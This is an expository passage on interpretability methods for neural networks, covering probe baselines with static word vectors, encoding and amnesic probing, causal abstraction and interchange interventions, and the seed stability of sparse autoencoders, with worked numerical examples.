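In a board game, researchers know exactly what the network should be tracking. Ordinary language is harder to study because many properties of the world are reflected in which words appear together. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes on Llama 2 models could predict where places are and when historical figures died, and described such representations as basic ingredients of a world model.

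Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with *static word vectors*. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed once from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. "Sharp" has the same vector in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name at all. On Gurnee and Tegmark's own data, with 39,585 places and 37,539 people, linear probes on these averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. (An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.)

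Averaging word vectors gives two places called Springfield the same vector, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which are static too. The table covers the test items that have an article vector.

| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
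| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

A linear probe could get a high $R^2$ on this task even if the model had only one neuron for each country and no information about where any country is. The probe could set each neuron's weight to the country's average latitude, so the map would be in the probe's weights. Barenholtz tested this by using the average coordinates of each country as the prediction for every place in it, and got an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama's.

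Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated modestly with true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), so Llama's activations contain more than country labels. But when Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training, the predictions for that continent were poor for every type of vector, and worse overall than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. We would expect this if the probes had learned coordinates country by country, though extrapolating to an unseen continent is hard for any probe.

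The same baseline also did well on claims about inner states. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with published figures of 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models.

Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. Each article vector is already tied to the right place, such as a particular Springfield, whereas a language model has to work out which one is meant from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the same source as the place and date data. The largest language model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, and the baseline has no bearing on interventions such as those on OthelloGPT. It does show that decoding accuracy, even on new names, is weak evidence for a map or a timeline, and it is easy enough to run that there is little excuse for leaving it out.

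### Predicting activations from properties

Probe accuracies are also not comparable across properties. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) probed the speech model wav2vec2 and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy, but the speech sound with only 70.3%. This doesn't mean that the speaker accounts for more of the activations, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

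They therefore reversed the direction. An *encoding probe* takes a list of properties and predicts the activation vector, and the part it fails to predict is the unexplained variance,

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2,$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation of the activations around their mean. The researchers fit the probe with all the properties, leave one out, fit it again and see how much $UV$ rises. If grammatical category only seemed readable because it correlates with word identity, removing it should make no difference as long as word identity stays in.

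In the basic speech model, leaving out the speaker raised $UV$ less than leaving out the speech sounds did, although the probe accuracies might suggest the opposite. Probe accuracy and contribution to predicting the activations differed most in a version tuned to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from that version's top layers, but the speech sounds contributed almost nothing to predicting the activations, and leaving out the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. In the text model BERT, grammar and word identity each explained variance that the other did not.

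Encoding probes also handle the matching property correctly. Colour and shape together predict network A's activations perfectly, so adding or removing the match as an input does not change the prediction. But the researcher still has to choose suitable features. In OthelloGPT, black and white have almost no linear relationship to "mine" and "yours" when averaged over turns, so an encoding probe given only the colours would explain hardly any of the ownership signal.

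Variance also doesn't measure importance. If a layer holds $(10c, s)$, colour accounts for about 99% of its variance and shape for 1%, but the next layer can multiply the shape by 10 and rely on both equally. Shen and colleagues note that a property's measured contribution depends on how many numbers the researcher uses to describe it. They also note that the method is observational, so it can't show what the network does with the information.

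### Removing what the probe can read

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, one can remove it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method called *amnesic probing*. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, they used a linear probe to find the directions that carry a property, removed those directions from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. For a single direction $w$, the removal is

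$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

In network A this turns $(c, s)$ into $(0, s)$. If the output doesn't change, the network wasn't using the colour, however accurately a probe could read it. Harding's test of the "use" criterion relies on this kind of intervention, while the test of misrepresentation relies on one that corrects the encoding. In the earlier BERT example, changing the encoding of "waltzes" from verb to noun should make the model accept the sentence.

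A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because removing a direction may damage other features that overlap with it. For example, if the second and third of the three features at 120 degrees in a plane are active, their vectors, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, add up to $(-1, 0)$, from which the network can recover both at half strength. Removing the first feature's direction, $(1, 0)$, leaves $(0, 0)$, the same as if no feature were active. Performance would drop even though the first feature was absent from the input. Removing random directions as a control shows whether a drop of that size is normal, but a random direction may not overlap with the same features.

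If performance does not drop, the result is also ambiguous. A linear probe for black and white finds almost no colour direction in OthelloGPT, so an amnesic test with those labels would have little to remove and could suggest that the model ignores who owns the discs. Later layers may also restore what the researcher removed. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the layer after an edit changed the disc back, so they had to repeat the edit at the following layers to make it last.

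A model can also rely only partly on the representation that a probe reads. From about the middle of a game, OthelloGPT often predicted legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly, so it can't have needed the complete board for those predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty. Yet editing the board representation in the second half of games changed the predicted moves as intended, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. Late in the game, the model seems to have more than one way to find a legal move, and only some of them use the board representation that the probe reads.

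## Why intervention tests can fit more than one structure

In OthelloGPT, turning a black disc white also changes its owner, so a successful edit couldn't show whether the model represents colour or ownership. For a stricter test, researchers can compare the network with a whole algorithm that solves the same task. They decide which activations hold each of the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing those activations affects the network's answer in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's. If the two agree under every such change, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

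An intervention test rules out many explanations that a probe would allow, because a probe can detect information that the network does not use. But several algorithms can pass the test on the same network, and the number that pass depends on how freely researchers may choose which activations count as holding a variable.

### Swapping one variable

Psychologists have used a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract thinking in children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Two circles beside two stars should get a "yes", and so should a circle and a square beside a star and a moon. Two circles beside a star and a moon should get a "no". The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

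Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that implements this algorithm. In a simplified version, the objects are four numbers, each 0 or 1, and the first layer computes

$$h = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)\big).$$

The first two neurons are both 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. The last two do the same for the second pair. Later layers compute $|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)|$ and output "yes" if the result is 0.

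An *interchange intervention* can test whether the first two neurons hold the result for the first pair. The network runs on a *base* input and a *source* input, then runs on the base input again with those two neurons' activations copied from the source run.

| Run | Input | First pair | Second pair | Activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | match | differ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |
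| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | differ | match | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no |
| Base after the swap | | differ | differ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | yes |

The algorithm also outputs "yes" when it takes "differ" for the first pair from the source and keeps "differ" for the second pair. Both original runs gave "no", so the "yes" can't have come from copying either run's answer. Copying the first and third neurons instead would have left the activations unchanged, and the network would have output "no", which counts against those neurons as the location.

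*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

### Learning where to swap

The hand-built network gives each variable its own neurons, but trained networks tend not to. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier researchers failed to find such neurons in a network trained on this task, but that rotating the activation vectors revealed both variables.

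Researchers therefore use an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that turns an activation vector into a new list of numbers of the same length. They swap some entries of the new list, apply the inverse function, and let the network continue from the result:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

In *distributed alignment search*, researchers fix in advance which entries stand for which variable, freeze the network, and train $\phi$ so that the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. They then measure IIA on pairs of inputs held back from training. The method tests neurons if $\phi$ leaves the vector unchanged, and directions if $\phi$ is a rotation. With a rotation, network B, which had no colour neuron, can pass as easily as network A.

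However, because the training targets come from the algorithm, a flexible enough map might learn to compute the algorithm's outputs itself, just as a nonlinear probe could compute whether colour and shape match in a network that never compared them.

### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem has no limit if the map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, given five conditions:

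- The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an endless one, as sentences and digital images do.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At each layer and for each possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is wide and deep enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have a neuron in the right order, with one to spare in every layer.
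- The network solves the task.

The result covers only swaps of values that real inputs produce, including values that arise after earlier swaps. These are the swaps researchers test in practice.

Network A's layer, for example, holds colour $c$ and shape $s$, each +1 or −1. Suppose later layers report whether the two match. One algorithm stores the colour and the shape, then compares them. Another stores the colour and whether the two match, then reports the match without using the colour. The two algorithms label the four hidden states differently.

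| Hidden state | Colour, shape | Colour, match | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1, +1 | +1, yes | match |
| (1, −1) | +1, −1 | +1, no | no match |
| (−1, 1) | −1, +1 | −1, no | no match |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −1 | −1, yes | match |

Suppose the base is (−1, −1), the source is (1, 1), and we swap the colour. In the first algorithm, the colour becomes +1 and the shape stays −1, so the answer should change to "no match". In the second, the colour becomes +1 and the match stays "yes", so the answer should still be "match". The network's output fits both predictions because "swapping the colour" produces the state (1, −1) under the first set of labels and (1, 1) under the second.

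Neither algorithm could have failed the test, because every swap gives one of the four labels, each label belongs to one hidden state, and the network answers correctly from all four states. There are $4! = 24$ ways to assign the four labels to the states, and each defines an algorithm with an IIA of 100%. Many of these differ only in the names of the values or the order of the variables. Ignoring those differences leaves three algorithms, the third of which stores the shape and the match. The map for the second algorithm is simple. It keeps the first number and flips the sign of the second whenever the first is negative.

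The general proof needs two more steps. First, the map gives every hidden state new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the state. This is possible because there are only countably many states but uncountably many numbers to choose from. Any single coordinate then determines every variable of the algorithm.

Second, swaps may produce combinations that no input produces. If an algorithm stored colour, shape and match separately, a swap could give it colour +1, shape +1 and "no match". The inverse map sends each such combination to an unused activation vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Slightly changing an activation vector that clearly favours one answer doesn't change the answer, so each answer has a whole region of vectors, and an unused one is always available.

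The inverse map in this construction has the algorithm's answers built into it, and the rest of the network only has to turn an activation vector into the chosen answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They prove that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

### What the maps learned in practice

Sutter and colleagues then trained alignment maps on real networks, starting with one that had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. With a nonlinear map, IIA for the two-variable algorithm was close to perfect in all three layers. With rotations, it fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher could take as evidence that the network no longer used the two variables there. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the map.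 With the nonlinear map, IIA also exceeded 80% in the first layer of a randomly initialised network, which had not learned the task.

The most informative test used networks with a known algorithm. Let A, B and C each stand for whether a pair of inputs matches. "(A and B) or (B and C)" always has the same value as "B and (A or C)", but the two formulas have different intermediate values. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first formula's intermediate values in chosen second-layer neurons, and others to hold the second formula's values there. Linear maps gave near-perfect IIA for the formula a network had learned, but only about 75% or 65% for the other. Nonlinear maps almost eliminated this difference.

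They also tested Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even on sentences absent from the maps' training data, so the maps had not simply memorised their examples.

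The random models don't satisfy the theorem's last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. They show a weakness of IIA, which is computed only from runs with a swap. Without a swap, $\phi$ and its inverse cancel out, and the model still fails the task. A network can therefore have an IIA of 100% even if it can't do the task on its own, although comparing IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy would reveal the problem.

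Some alignments proved too hard to learn. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object, then computes the answer from that copy and the other inputs. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. All 1.28 million inputs gave distinct activations, so information about the first object was still present. But the activations could be extremely close together when inputs agreed on which pairs matched. In the third layer, the smallest distances between such activations were about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that did not agree.

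Geiger and colleagues say that these maps are hard to learn, and take this as a sign of how contrived they are. That argument is fair for this algorithm but too strong for the others, which Sutter and colleagues aligned with little trouble.

### Several explanations without a flexible map

Restricting the map to single neurons would not guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so its six hidden neurons form only $2^6 - 1 = 63$ non-empty groups.

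Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. The first looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then works out which logic gate each of its neurons computes. Many circuits made no errors, and a given circuit could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its variables. They tested only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both reached an IIA of 100%, each in more than one set of neurons.

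A network may really contain several copies of one algorithm, so finding it in several places isn't necessarily a fault in the method. It is more troubling to find two different algorithms in the same network. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is true, but not both", or as "the first is true and the second isn't, or the reverse". The two algorithms use different intermediate results, so they give different accounts of what the network computes along the way.

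However, XOR has only four inputs and so only 16 base–source pairs, which is little evidence for telling algorithms apart. Larger tasks provide more tests but also allow more algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also question whether explanations have to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This would suit an engineer but not someone trying to establish where a network stores a goal.

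### Does a rock compute?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects in 1988. He held that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states.

Suppose the automaton goes through states P, Q, P, Q in four seconds. The rock changes slightly all the time, so it is in a different physical state each second, say $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we count $r_1$ and $r_3$ as P, and $r_2$ and $r_4$ as Q, the rock has gone through the same sequence.

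David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object implements a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it happened not to be in. He added that a computational state usually has several components, each of which needs its own part of the object. The labels on the rock meet neither requirement, because they cover only what actually happened and each label applies to the rock's whole state.

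Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter's theorem is a stronger version of the triviality argument, because the unrestricted maps also pass interchange interventions, which test what would happen if a variable had a different value. The theorem shows that once a network gives the right answers, passing these tests adds almost no information about its internal algorithm unless something restricts the map. It doesn't apply to the rock in the triviality argument, because it covers only systems that already solve the task.

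Chalmers's requirement of separate parts could provide such a restriction. An unrestricted map gives each variable its own coordinate, but that coordinate may depend on every neuron in the layer. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons would exclude these maps, but it would also exclude network B and the trained networks in which hierarchical equality appeared only after a rotation.

### Which maps should count?

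Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any invertible map. A researcher could use even a contrived map to control the network as if it were running the algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that the theorem's proof could serve as a recipe for building such a map. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for hierarchical equality with two inner parts. One checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses its result. The other computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A suitable map turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair separately and then compares the results, because comparing the first pair's result with the final answer reveals whether the second pair matches. But setting the first pair's result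 to "match" requires rewiring the second part so that it uses only the second pair. Many people would hesitate to say that the circuit checks the pairs separately, and Geiger and colleagues think this is because the algorithm is a poor explanation of the circuit. They hold that the proper restriction on maps depends on the explanation's purpose, such as predicting answers to new inputs or the effects of further training.

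Researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones. Tests on networks with a known algorithm give this some support, because linear maps identified the right algorithm. But those networks had been trained to store the variables in chosen neurons, which guaranteed a linear encoding. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA under linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas a large nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

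Using linear maps to test whether networks encode variables linearly is also circular, because such maps would miss nonlinear encodings like the onion codes of small recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues know of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, so restricting the tests to linear maps is a reasonable assumption for these models, though it may not always hold.

Even in network A, more than one algorithm can fit when the map must be linear. Suppose the later layers answer "match" when $|c-s|$ is less than 1. The linear map $(c, s) \to (c, c-s)$ fits the algorithm that stores colour and match, because swapping the first coordinate never affects the answer and swapping the second always copies the source's answer. The map that leaves $c$ and $s$ unchanged is also linear, and it fits the algorithm that stores colour and shape.

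Linear maps can also find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in a paper on *subspace patching*, which swaps the part of an activation vector that lies along chosen directions. Sutter and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that the swap can change the output by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature.

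A layer with three neurons is enough to produce the effect. For an input $x$ of +1 or −1, let the activations be $(x, x, 0)$ and the output be $h_1 + 2h_3$. The output doesn't depend on the second neuron, and the third could affect it but is always 0, so swapping either neuron alone doesn't change the output. Suppose we instead swap the component along the direction $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, using $x = -1$ as the base input and $x = +1$ as the source. The activations change from $(-1, -1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0, 1)$, and the output changes from −1 to $-1 + 2 = 1$, as if $x$ had been +1. The same works in reverse, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, even though the swap never changes the first neuron, which normally carries $x$ to the output.

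Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Both sides are partly right about the three-neuron case. The direction controls the output, so it is a cause in the interventionist sense, but the network doesn't store $x$ there in any ordinary run.

One can partly check for this by testing whether ordinary inputs ever produce activations like the edited ones. No input produces $(-1, 0, 1)$, so the check would catch that edit. It would also catch the linear map for colour and match in network A, which can produce states such as $(-1, -3)$. It would not catch the sign-flipping map for the same algorithm, because swaps under that map always end in one of the four ordinary states. In network A, excluding the algorithm that stores colour and match therefore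 requires both this check and a restriction to linear maps.

A more general restriction is to limit the map's complexity, which doesn't assume that encodings are linear. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, simpler maps became sufficient for near-perfect IIA. An eight-layer map worked throughout, maps with one or two layers worked only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Comparing the full curve of accuracy against map complexity with that of a random network can therefore show something about what training changed. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same disagreement about probes. Some have since applied control tasks to causal abstraction too, but Sutter and colleagues regard the question as unresolved.

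Requiring generalisation is better justified, because an explanation that fails on new inputs isn't much use. But the result depends heavily on what counts as new. The maps for random Pythia models worked on unseen sentences that contained familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored fairly high. One plausible reason is that a map for a random network has to learn separately how to make the network output each name, while a trained network already has a general way to do so.

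This test separated a trained network from an untrained one, but it didn't show whether the linear or the nonlinear maps were better, and it involved only one algorithm. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency is Turkish lira. That is closer to what an explanation should provide, because the researchers had to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

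Further training can distinguish between explanations that ordinary inputs can't. In network A, both algorithms give the right answer to every input. But a linear output layer retrained to output only the shape can succeed by using the second neuron. This fits the algorithm that stores colour and shape, but not the one that stores colour and match, because shape is the product of colour and match, and a linear layer can't multiply them.

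## Whether sparse autoencoders find the network's own features

Probes and intervention tests require researchers to choose a property or an algorithm in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. Researchers train it on many activation vectors from one place in a network, and it learns a dictionary of directions that can rebuild each vector from just a few entries. They then look at the inputs that activate an entry and try to describe what it responds to. They hope the entries correspond to features the network itself uses.

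### Rebuilding a vector from a few directions

SAE's *encoder* turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and its *decoder* turns that list into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one *latent*. The latent's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction along which the encoder measures $x$, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the decoder adds back. SAE researchers usually call latents "features", which assumes that they are the network's own features, a claim that needs to be shown.

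The function $\sigma$ keeps most of the list at zero. In the original design it is a ReLU, and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i,$$

so that every bit of activation has a cost. (An SAE could dodge the cost with tiny activations and huge decoder columns, so researchers usually fix the columns' length at 1.) A *TopK* SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. For example, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on the 512-number activation vectors of Pythia-70m, with $k$ between 64 and 256.

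This design makes several assumptions about how the network encodes things:

- An activation vector is a sum of directions, plus a constant, and each direction is the same for every input.
- Only a few directions are present at a time.
- A direction can be present to any positive degree but never negatively, so opposites need two latents.
- One linear measurement followed by a cut-off is enough to detect each of them.
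- A single token's vector at a single layer contains everything needed to recognise a feature.

Some of these assumptions fail in the earlier examples. The onion codes of small recurrent networks take more than one step to read, and GPT-OSS spreads sentence structure over several tokens. An SAE trained on such activations would still produce a dictionary and might reconstruct the vectors well, so good reconstruction does not confirm the assumptions. The training objective also rewards capturing variance in the activations, whether or not the network uses it, so an SAE can leave out a low-variance feature that the next layer relies on.

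### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs find the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their latents first. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B,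 30% were shared.

Chance can't explain the shared latents. Cosine similarities between random directions in a 768-dimensional space have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a similarity of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations above zero. But some unshared latents are interpretable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. When nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

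Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found the same ordering in GPT-2, and their figures show that the extra agreement comes with a tradeoff. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds and estimated how often each latent reappeared in another SAE, counting a match when the two decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if at most 5%. The table compares several designs with 16,384 latents each.

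| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of $k$ at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a cut-off for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable SAE design here is also the worst at reconstruction, so choosing an SAE purely for agreement between seeds would lose some of the information in the activations.

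The ordering isn't settled, though. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, and reported a score of about 0.80 for TopK on language-model activations. Their score is the average cosine similarity of paired latents, so it can't be compared with a percentage of shared latents. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only 50% would pass the 0.7 rule. Different numbers of *dead* latents, which never activate, may also explain part of the conflict.

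Stability can depend heavily on $k$, the number of active latents per token. Lim and colleagues counted a latent as stable only if it had a match in both of two other seeds. By this measure, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, the SAE could use half as many latents per token as there are dimensions, so its code was barely sparse. Only about 21% of its latents activated often enough to analyse, and about 16% of those were stable.

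All these comparisons kept the data order fixed, so they measure stability only across starting weights. Lim and colleagues expect a shared order to make latents easier to match. The analysed network was also the same in every run, so changes in the network can't explain the instability.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by removing random sets of stable or unstable latents and measuring the damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on that reconstruction. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate. Removing unstable latents still did much less damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, which more often responded to phrases.

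In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. A readable description is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned, and stability seems to be a better sign.

### Two dictionaries for one circle

Two SAEs can have no latents in common and still cover the same space. Suppose activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. In one run, the SAE learns four latents pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In another, all four are shifted by 45 degrees. Each latent projects the activation vector onto its own direction, and a ReLU sets negative values to zero.

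| Point on the circle | Latents at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Latents at 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 30° | 0.87, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.97, 0, 0, 0.26 |
| 45° | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

In both runs, adding up the directions in these amounts rebuilds every point exactly, and the activations sum to $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ on average. The sparsity penalty is therefore the same, and training does not favour either set. If the circle stood for the time of year, with 1 January at 0 degrees, a researcher might describe the first set as "early January", "early April" and so on, and the second as "mid-February", "mid-May" and so on, and both lists would look sensible.

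The nearest latents in the two runs have a cosine similarity of $\cos 45° \approx 0.707$. With the usual threshold of 0.70, all four therefore count as shared, but with a threshold of 0.71 none would. Comparing the planes the latents span avoids this problem. The latent at 0 degrees is about 0.707 times the sum of the latents at 45 and 315 degrees, and each of the others is likewise a scaled sum of its two nearest latents in the other run, so both sets span the same plane.

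Now suppose the data lie only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The first set needs one latent per point, for a penalty of 1, while the second needs two, for a penalty of 1.41, so sparsity now favours the first set. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that generalises this. Suppose each activation vector is a sum of at most $k$ dictionary directions, with positive or negative coefficients, and no vector can be written as such a sum in two different ways. With enough suitable data, the dictionary is then unique, apart from the order and scaling of its entries. The evenly filled circle breaks the second condition, because any two latents that aren't opposite each other can be combined to produce every point in the plane.

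The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real SAE will find a unique dictionary. It assumes perfect reconstruction, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAE left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The guarantee also requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitable data points for a dictionary of $n$ latents, which is about $10^{363}$ when $n$ is 16,384 and $k$ is 64. Fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues used 50,000 random points in a synthetic test with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, where the formula gives 940,800. A TopK SAE still recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. However, they had set the TopK SAE's number of latents and $k$ to the correct values, which nobody knows for a language model.

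Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the circle's problem in GPT-2. The unstable latents from different runs lay mostly in the same subspace, even though the individual latents didn't match. To test whether a shared subspace could cause this mismatch, they made synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

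This shows that the mechanism can work, though the authors don't claim that it explains every unstable latent. In GPT-2, the subspace was far bigger than a plane. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That difference is real, but the subspace still covers too much of the space to locate the unstable latents precisely.

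Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalise this explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. Language models arrange things like days, colours and temperatures along curves and surfaces, and an SAE can cover such a shape with latents that each respond to one region of it. The paper calls this *tiling*. Many tilings may be equally good, so different seeds may produce different ones. Tiling would also explain why changing a single latent often works badly. On the circle, adding 1 unit of the 0-degree latent to the point at 90 degrees gives $(1, 1)$, which is off the circle.

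Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable, and that crowding was the best single predictor of stability. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate. They also checked whether stable latents passed the 0.7 rule merely because some latent happened to be nearby. The activations of stable latents and their partners had a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the correlation would be 0.59 for the 0-degree and 45-degree latents on the circle. Most stable latents therefore match their partners more closely than two rotated tilings of a circle would. This check doesn't rule out that the unstable latents are rotations of one another.

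### Can training make the runs agree?

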